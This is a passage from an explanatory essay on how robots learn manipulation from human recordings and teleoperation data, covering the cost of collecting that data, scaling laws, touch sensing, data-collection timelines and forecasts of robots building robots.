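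A small amount of matched data then made the human recordings more useful. People wearing gloves recorded about 50 hours of 344 tabletop tasks, and operators steering the robot recorded 4 hours of the same tasks with the cameras in the same positions. After training on this data, the model could learn a new task from 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration. Zheng and colleagues report success rates of 88 per cent for folding a shirt and 55 per cent for unscrewing bottles, though they gave credit for partly finished work. The model failed without the large video dataset or the matched data.

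Generalist's results and Zheng's both suggest that a developer with enough human recordings can pretrain a model without a large robot dataset. Kareer and colleagues had only 14 hours of human data, which was enough to add a task to a model that could already control a robot, but not to teach a model how to move a robot in the first place. All three approaches still needed some robot data, from a single demonstration to about an hour or more per task, except when GEN-1.5 copied an example with no further training.

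### The missing sense of touch

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that no amount of video can teach robots to use their hands the way people do. At the time, Figure AI and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids largely on video of people at work. Brooks is a veteran roboticist whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investment.

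He starts from speech, images and text, the fields where learning from large datasets has succeeded. In each case, engineers could build on existing ways to record and transmit the information that people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. But nobody can yet record and replay touch in anything like its full detail, and people rely on touch constantly. The palm side of a hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force.

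Brooks illustrates this with an experiment by the researcher Roland Johansson. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When she tried again with anaesthetised fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled as she turned it round, and took four times as long. A video of her first attempt shows where her fingers went but not the pressure that let her feel that the match was secure.

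The best reply is that robots have since learned fine manipulation without touch sensing. Zheng and colleagues' robot separated one card from a tightly stacked deck, unscrewed bottle caps and moved liquid with a syringe. Its policy received camera images, an instruction and joint positions, but no touch readings. Joint positions give some indirect information about contact, because a finger that stops short of its target has probably hit something. Wrist cameras also give a closer view of the fingers than a person usually has.

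These results count against the claim that video alone cannot teach finger skills, but they don't show that touch is unnecessary. Even with up to 100 demonstrations of each task, the robot often failed to finish. When it learned to unscrew a bottle from a single robot demonstration, a typical failure was an unstable grip after the cap came off, which a sense of touch might have helped prevent. Johansson's subject eventually lit the match, but she had a lifetime of practice with normal fingertips and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

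Brooks's objection applies most strongly to head cameras and internet video. With a handheld gripper, a person feels the object's resistance through the handle and adjusts, so the recorded movements reflect the forces even when no sensor measures them. Generalist considers this an advantage over teleoperation, whose operators usually can't feel the object and so move more slowly. Touch sensors in the gripper's fingers can record some of the missing force data. Brooks praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person's gloved hand drives a robot hand mounted about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand's sensors record the contact, but each person collecting data needs a robot hand.

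### From robots to paid recorders

Without robots, wages become the main cost of collecting data. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, a CNN report by Stephanie Yang, describes how Micro1, a Californian company, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries record themselves doing chores. Each receives a head mount for a camera, filming instructions and a list of chores such as cooking, cleaning and pet care. They have to alternate between assignments and submit at least 10 hours of video a week. Together they submit more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours each. The 96 phone-packing robots would need about 240 working days to collect that monthly total.

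Arian Sadeghi, who runs Micro1's robotics data business, said robots probably need billions of hours of recordings. He sells this data, and nobody knows the true requirement, but even one billion hours would take Micro1 about 520 years to collect at its current rate. Collecting that much in three years would take roughly 700,000 people, each recording 40 hours a month. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, found that only about half of the footage his contractors submitted was usable. If the same were true here, collecting one billion usable hours in three years would take 1.4 million people.

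Recorders earn $5 to $20 an hour depending on the region, according to Yang, and an American can earn up to three times as much as a worker in Vietnam or India. If half the footage is usable, a usable hour costs $10 to $40 in wages before annotation. In China, recording with handheld grippers pays 20 yuan ($2.80) an hour. The Standard also reports a daily rate of 200 yuan, which implies a ten-hour day if the two rates are equivalent. The collectors repeat actions such as tightening screws, picking fruit or folding clothes in factories, supermarkets and homes.

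The collection times in *DUET* show how much money recording people can save. If each robot costs $5.20 an hour and the two operators each earn $30 an hour, an average teleoperated episode costs $4.47. Three human episodes, which were at least as useful for training, cost $2.11 in wages. At the Chinese wage, the teleoperated episode costs $1.02 and the three human ones $0.20. The saving is about half at the high wage and four fifths at the low one, where the robots account for most of the cost of teleoperation.

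People can also record work they are already paid to do. Labellerr AI, a data company, began filming workers in Indian factories in 2026. The developer then pays mainly for cameras and processing, so the data is cheap, as it is from a robot whose work covers its costs. But recordings from an assembly line, like those from a welding robot, may add many hours and little variety. Zheng and colleagues' 20,854 hours, by contrast, cover 6,015 tasks in 9,869 places, an average of about three and a half hours per task.

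Labellerr's co-founder Puneet Jindal expects demand for human recordings to stay strong for three years. After that, he thinks better simulation or software that converts YouTube videos into a first-person view could replace some of the recordings. He also told Yang that robotics laboratories don't know what data they will need in 12 months. The people who make the recordings therefore have little assurance that the work will last, even as companies try to recruit more of them.

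Privacy may also limit how many people can take part. A head camera in a home films relatives, visitors, letters and screens as well as the wearer's hands. The wearer can agree to this for pay, but not on behalf of a guest. In a factory, workers may find it hard to refuse when their employer wants the footage, and a supermarket's customers may not realise that someone is filming. Blurring faces would do little harm to training, since the robot learns from hands and objects, but a voice or the layout of a home can also identify someone. Consent is also difficult to withdraw, because even if a company deletes a recording, a model already trained on it keeps what it learned unless the company retrains it without that recording.

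Some research collections restrict access to their recordings. Users must accept an agreement before downloading Ego4D, which contains 3,670 hours of first-person video from nine countries. Handheld grippers avoid part of the problem because their cameras point at the fingers and the objects between them, so they record less of the room and fewer people.

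## How fast embodied capabilities can grow

Companies can collect recordings of people much faster than recordings of robots. How much the extra data improves a robot depends on how quickly its errors fall as the data grows, and on whether something other than data limits its performance.

### What more data buys

Generalist published a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's error to the amount of data, for its GEN-0 model:

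*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the next movement in recordings of a task, after some training on that task. *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*c and α are constants that researchers estimate from measurements. To halve the error, a developer needs a larger dataset *D*′ such that

(*D*c / *D*′)^α = ½ × (*D*c / *D*)^α

*D*c cancels, leaving *D*′ / *D* = 2^(1/α). Halving the error takes 4 times the data if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times if α is 0.1. Starting from 270,000 hours and adding 10,000 a week, as it did in 2025, Generalist would need about a year and a half to quadruple its data and about 530 years to multiply it by 1,024.

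Measured exponents cover a range at least this wide. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm by imitation to push a square peg into a hole. They fitted the same kind of formula to the failure rate instead of the prediction error.

| Gap between peg and hole | α | Data needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
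| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

In their fit, the data needed for any given success rate grows without bound as the gap approaches 2.35 millimetres. The 2.35-millimetre limit depends on the whole system, and adding a wrist camera or using better demonstrations lowered it. A developer facing such a limit would probably do better to buy a camera before buying more data. The limit applies only to imitation in this set-up. Luo and colleagues' robots fitted computer parts together in every test after a few hours of practice with human corrections.

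The forecast also depends on the shape of the formula. In Zheng and colleagues' law for recordings of people, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same amount, whereas in Generalist's it cuts the error by the same percentage. *UniWAM* (2026), which trained models on up to 5,000 hours of robot data with or without an equal amount of human video, also reports a fixed reduction per doubling. The two shapes are hard to tell apart over the range that researchers have measured. A law of Generalist's type drawn through the two ends of Zheng's curve, at 1,000 and 20,000 hours, stays within 3 per cent of it in between. Beyond 20,000 hours they diverge. The error would fall to half its 20,000-hour level at about 245,000 hours under Zheng's formula, but at about 1.7 million under the other.

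Neither formula includes a floor, meaning the part of the error that no amount of data can remove. *Physical AI* explains that scaling laws for language models usually have one. For robots, a floor could arise because people perform the same task slightly differently each time, so nobody could predict their movements exactly. If the floor were more than half of today's error, no dataset would be large enough to halve that error.

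### Variety and repetition

Hours are a crude measure of data, because the thousandth recording of one kitchen adds much less than the first recording of another. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured these effects separately in an early study of scaling on real robots. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and tested the resulting policies in over 15,000 attempts. The robot's tasks included placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad and pouring water from a bottle into a mug.

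As the number of places and objects in the training data grew, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law, the form that Generalist later used. Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping after about 50 per place. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, each with its own object, and at about 1,600 with 32 places. Policies trained on 32 places succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of attempts at four tasks in places that were not in the training data. Four people recorded the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon.

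Near-perfect performance would take much more data. Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 at placing the mouse would require 1,191 combinations of place and object, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per combination. The same four people could record them in about 19 afternoons if they already had access to 1,191 places with a different mouse in each. The team did not test this prediction, which extrapolates from at most 32 combinations and covers only one simple task.

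Later studies support the emphasis on variety but also show gains from larger datasets. According to *Physical AI*, training a walking policy on more kinds of simulated bodies prepared it for unfamiliar bodies better than adding data for the same ones. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increased real-robot pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the resulting models on 25 tasks. The success rate kept rising as data was added, and the trend was similar on three types of robot. Larger datasets usually also contain more tasks and places, so this result does not show that repetition alone would help.

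Adding hours of badly labelled data can be worse than adding none. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added human video labelled in different ways. One method estimated hand movements. Another used a model that infers an abstract code for the action between consecutive frames.

| Human video | Success with hand-movement labels | Success with inferred codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
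| 1,000 hours | 58% | 63% |
| 3,000 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 5,000 hours | 55% | 85% |

Each figure averages 60 attempts and could be off by about 12 percentage points. The drop from 75 to 55 per cent is larger than chance would usually produce, but most of it comes from one task with cups, where success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. At only 3,000 hours, there was little difference between the labelling methods.

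### Why prediction error is not task success

Most large scaling studies measure prediction error because a computer can calculate it from recordings, whereas measuring success requires robots and people. But a policy with lower prediction error can still be worse at the task. Suppose a cup stands in the robot's way, and the robot can pass it 10 centimetres to either side. In the recording, the person went right. A policy that goes left succeeds despite being 20 centimetres off, while a policy that goes straight ahead is only 10 centimetres off but knocks the cup over.

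Small errors can also build up until an attempt fails. Averaging the error over a whole recording hides the moments when this begins, because it gives the second when the gripper closes the same weight as every other second.

Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often did not match real performance, and Xu and colleagues found it unreliable in simulation. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often. Even Generalist, which bases its law on prediction error, reports that models with higher prediction error can be better starting points for learning by trial and error. These models tend to preserve several ways of doing a task rather than just one.

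However, Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error strongly tracked the performance of real robots as they added human video, and *UniWAM* reports the same for its mixed data. When Generalist tested models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were scoring, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. One explanation that fits most of this evidence is that error and success improve together when a developer only adds data, but that error is a poor guide for comparing methods or stages of training.

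Even if the link is reliable, tasks with many steps will be hard to complete consistently. If a robot fails 5 per cent of the time at each of ten steps, it completes the whole task 60 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate of each step raises this to 78 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent requires a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent per step, a fiftyfold reduction. If α is 0.5, that takes 2,500 (50²) times as much data. Practice is likely to be a more efficient way to remove the last failures, because a robot that practises gathers data on its own mistakes.

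### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg made the best-known estimate of how long data collection could take by comparing the 100,000 years of text and images behind a large model with the one year of data in the largest robot dataset. In August 2025 he calculated that, at one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. In an interview published a week later, *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025), he added that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight more hours of data.

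The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up. If it begins at *R* years of data per year and doubles every year, the total after *T* years is

*R* × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2

The table shows how long it would take to gather 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours, from three starting rates.

| Starting rate | If the rate stays constant | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of data per year (Goldberg's assumption) | 100,000 years | 16 years |
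| 10,000 hours a week (Generalist in 2025) | 1,700 years | 10 years |
| 160,000 hours a month (Micro1's recorders) | 460 years | 8 years |

Eight years of doubling would be hard but not absurd. Micro1 would need about 1.3 million recorders by the end, up from 4,000 now. At its current pay of $5 to $20 an hour, wages for all 877 million hours would total $4 billion to $18 billion.

It is unclear whether the rate of collection is doubling every year. Generalist said in November 2025 that its pace was accelerating. By the following April, its dataset would have reached about 490,000 hours at a constant 10,000 hours a week, or about 520,000 if the weekly rate had been doubling every year. The company's rounded figures, including a total of more than 500,000 hours, are consistent with both.

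The table also treats every hour of data as equally useful, whatever its quality. Ye and colleagues warn that more data helps little when recordings are repetitive, mislabelled or badly synchronised. If only half the footage is usable, the constant-rate estimate for Micro1 doubles from 460 years to more than 900. If collection instead doubles every year, the same loss adds only one year to the wait, because the final year brings in as much as all the earlier years together. The estimate therefore depends more on how long the growth lasts than on the exact target.

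Another uncertainty is how much robot data an hour of human recording can replace. Goldberg's estimate concerned video paired with a robot's motor commands, which recordings of people lack. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, three human episodes could more than replace one robot episode. Human data can compare better per hour, because people can record demonstrations faster than they can teleoperate a robot. *Physical AI* describes the EgoMimic experiment, in which people recorded about 1,400 demonstrations in an hour, compared with 135 by teleoperation. Adding an hour of the human data improved the policy more than adding an hour of robot data, though the robot's body and cameras closely matched the person's.

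Robots may also need much more or much less data than language models. Goldberg told The Robot Report that he expects them to need more, because physical skills are more complex. But developers now build policies on models that have already learned from text and images, so they no longer need robot data to learn what a towel is. *Physical AI* reports that 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came from sources other than mobile robots in homes. The trained model could still control such robots in homes that were not in its training data. If data collection started at Micro1's rate and that rate doubled every year, it would take 2 years to reach a target a hundred times smaller and 15 years to reach one a hundred times larger.

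### Goldberg's and Generalist's cases

Goldberg expects learning from data to outperform conventional engineering eventually, but he does not advise waiting for 100,000 years of data. He sees engineering as the quickest way to get robots into paid work, where they can collect that data. Engineers can divide a parcel-sorting robot's work into parts, such as recognising a parcel, choosing a grip and planning a path, then test and replace each part separately.

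The weakness of this approach is that robots doing one kind of job collect data only about that job. Ambi Robotics gathered data more than five times as fast as Goldberg's calculation assumes, but all of it came from handling packages. Such a company might take decades to get from parcels to kitchens if it moved one neighbouring skill at a time. Goldberg himself told The Robot Report that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive even within ten years.

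His forecast depends partly on the skill of robots' hands, and his evidence on this is now dated. He said in the same interview that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Within a year, Zheng and colleagues' robot had unscrewed bottles and separated a single card from a deck, and GEN-1.5 had opened jars. Both systems still failed often. These results make it hard to claim that robots cannot do such things at all, though they may still be unable to do them reliably in unfamiliar homes.

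Generalist takes nearly the opposite view. Its announcement of GEN-0 includes the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company argues that people with inexpensive devices can supply as much data as a developer needs, and that performance then improves predictably with data and computing. In its real-robot tests, more pretraining raised success rates even when the model had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. Models with about a billion parameters were too small to keep improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to learn.

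Read literally, however, the heading conflicts with the company's own law, which predicts that more data will always reduce the error. Generalist would also have little reason to collect another 10,000 hours a week if data no longer mattered. It achieved its best results, with success rates of up to 99 per cent, by combining all of its pretraining data with more than 550 hours of data on the tasks themselves. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a well-funded company can now buy broad data quickly enough to keep its models improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of data matter more than the volume.

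The two approaches are compatible. A company could use a model pretrained on recordings of people to make a robot useful sooner, add conventional engineering to make it reliable, and then collect data from its work. The approaches differ mainly on how soon robots can do without that engineering. GEN-1's 99 per cent success rate on three tasks is evidence that this could happen soon, but its developer chose the tasks, and at that rate a robot that packs a phone every 15 seconds would still make more than two mistakes an hour.

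### When a project has to wait for robots

More data would not remove every delay. Developing a new policy also takes ideas, code, computing and tests on robots, and an abundance of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such inputs complementary. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out a similar problem for programs in which some steps can run faster and others cannot. If *p* is the share of a project's time that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

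1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 50 working days, 10 of which the team spends waiting for robots to collect data or finish tests. The other 40 go to reading, programming and analysis. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the 40 days shrink to 4 and the project takes 14 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup is at most fivefold.

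| Share of time spent waiting for robots | Other work 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |

The shares are illustrative, since they vary between projects and few laboratories report them. A team training a walking robot in simulation may need only a few days on real hardware, while a team fixing the last failures in phone packing may spend most of its time on hardware.

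The usual reply is that the robot time is not fixed, because an AI system that plans experiments well could learn more from each robot-hour. For example, it could screen new policies in a world model and test only the best on real robots. If this cut the robot time from 10 days to 5, the maximum speedup of the 50-day project would rise from fivefold to tenfold.

Better pretraining also reduces the data each new task needs. *Physical AI* cites a Toyota Research Institute study in which pretrained models matched models trained on a single task while using a third to a fifth as much data for that task. Pretraining does less to reduce testing, because telling a 99 per cent success rate from 99.8 per cent takes about 1,460 trials per policy, however little data the policies were trained on.

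More robots shorten the wait when the work can run in parallel. With twice as many robots and half as many robot-hours per project, the 10 days fall to 2.5 and the maximum gain rises to twentyfold. But faster researchers are likely to produce more ideas to test, and Amdahl's formula doesn't include this extra testing because it holds the amount of work fixed. If a laboratory's programmers become ten times as productive, its robots may be booked for months.

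These replies weaken the limit but don't remove it. The faster the other work becomes, the more a developer gains from saving robot time. In the 14-day version of the project, waiting for robots takes 71 per cent of the schedule, so companies would have a strong reason to spend on simulators, automatic resets and larger fleets.

### Software progress and robotics research

Software has been advancing faster than physical skill. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI systems have begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He adds that these systems remain clumsy at other work and that he has failed to automate his own job. In the same year, the robot models π0.7, on new tasks, and GEN-1.5,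 after one demonstration, still failed in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of attempts.

The measures differ too much to give a single ratio between the two rates of progress. Part of the gap exists because a model can practise mathematics and programming at the speed of software, without anyone resetting a table between attempts.

Progress in software helps robotics in two ways. First, general-purpose models can control robots directly, as GPT-6 Astra did after at most three demonstrations in the *RoboICL* experiments. Binder notes that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Second, AI systems do parts of the research. GPT-4 wrote reward code in *Eureka*, and AI models labelled recordings for Chen's automatic judge.

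These examples show faster or cheaper steps, but not how much sooner a whole robotics project finishes. Writing a reward in minutes instead of days saves little time if the robot then practises for a week. The effect on the field could still be large, because AI has mostly sped up steps in simulation, where the amount of practice depends on computing power instead of robots. Walking is therefore likely to benefit more than handling cloth or fitting parts together.

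### Robots that build robots

A shortage of robots would matter much less if robots could build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". Once machines do all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, the number of human workers no longer limits output. The machines can make more machines, which add to production, so growth compounds.

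In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this transformation into three phases. At first, AI systems direct human workers. Then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to single atoms. The first phase does not require skilled robots, since an AI system could tell a person what to do through a headset. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, which would require machines far beyond any that exist, and the limits that natural resources would impose.

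Binder calculated a slower rate from existing industry. He used American government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment and buildings each one held. He then added robots and computer chips as goods that these industries would produce instead of hiring workers. A method by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests its output. The economy would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction times. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

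The growth is so fast because factories would no longer need workers. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. Robots and chips make up a small part of total output in Binder's model, so making them ten times as expensive barely changes the growth rate. He assumes no new technology, so his estimate is probably conservative.

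His central assumption is that AI can do all the work people do, including controlling robots. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He also points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the hardware is good enough once a capable mind controls it. In his example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and runs around the clock earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

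Teleoperation experiments support part of this argument. Physical Intelligence's experienced operators succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts to fold shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms, so a capable mind can do a good deal with current robots. But in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a successful episode took 5.4 times as long by teleoperation as by hand. At that speed, Binder's robot would take about 32 weeks to pay for itself. That is still an excellent investment, though one robot would no longer replace a person hour for hour.

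It is less clear whether such an AI would need much robot data. People learn most manual jobs in weeks or months, and a policy that learned as efficiently could be copied to every robot at once. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years would then be irrelevant. Current models fall well short of human efficiency, as GPT-6 Astra's trouble fitting a peg into a hole suggests. Brooks would add that people learn with a sense of touch that robots lack.

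Binder also considers the case where AI cannot automate every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. He expects researchers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The limit would be much lower if robots kept needing people as much as they do in training. In phone packing, resets and scoring between attempts take up 22 per cent of the cycle, which would cap growth at about 4.6-fold.

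*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how fast human managers and workers could expand production if robots suddenly became very useful and money were no obstacle. The estimates exclude any contribution from robots that build robots. Part of the evidence comes from earlier surges in demand. For example, American production of fighter planes had been growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War and then grew 2.8-fold each year.

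| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, recent trend | Annual output of humanoids | 6 months | Growth continues from a very small base |
| Denain and Rivière, after a surge in demand | Annual output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots | 10–16 months | Robots become very useful, and people still run the factories |
| Binder | Output of an automated economy | 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays | AI does all human work |
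| Davidson and MacAskill | The physical economy | 1 week, in the fastest case they discuss | Machines far more advanced than today's |

The first row is the least useful for forecasting. Denain and Rivière think the recent humanoid trend is anomalous, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, and companies spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider annual output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, mainly in the supply of precision gears.

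If a million working humanoids each recorded as many useful hours a day as the phone-packing robots, they would close Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years of data in about 200 days, though much of the data would be repetitive. But nobody will buy a million humanoids until they can do useful work, and the robots may need much of that data before they can. Self-reinforcing growth can therefore begin only after robots become useful in some other way, such as through Goldberg's narrow machines, Generalist's recordings or the general-purpose AI that Binder assumes.

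The dates are much less certain than the doubling times. Denain and Rivière chose 2027 as an illustration, and Binder writes that nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Steinhardt gives a 40 per cent chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari in 2030, which is one of the few forecasts of a physical skill with both a date and a probability.
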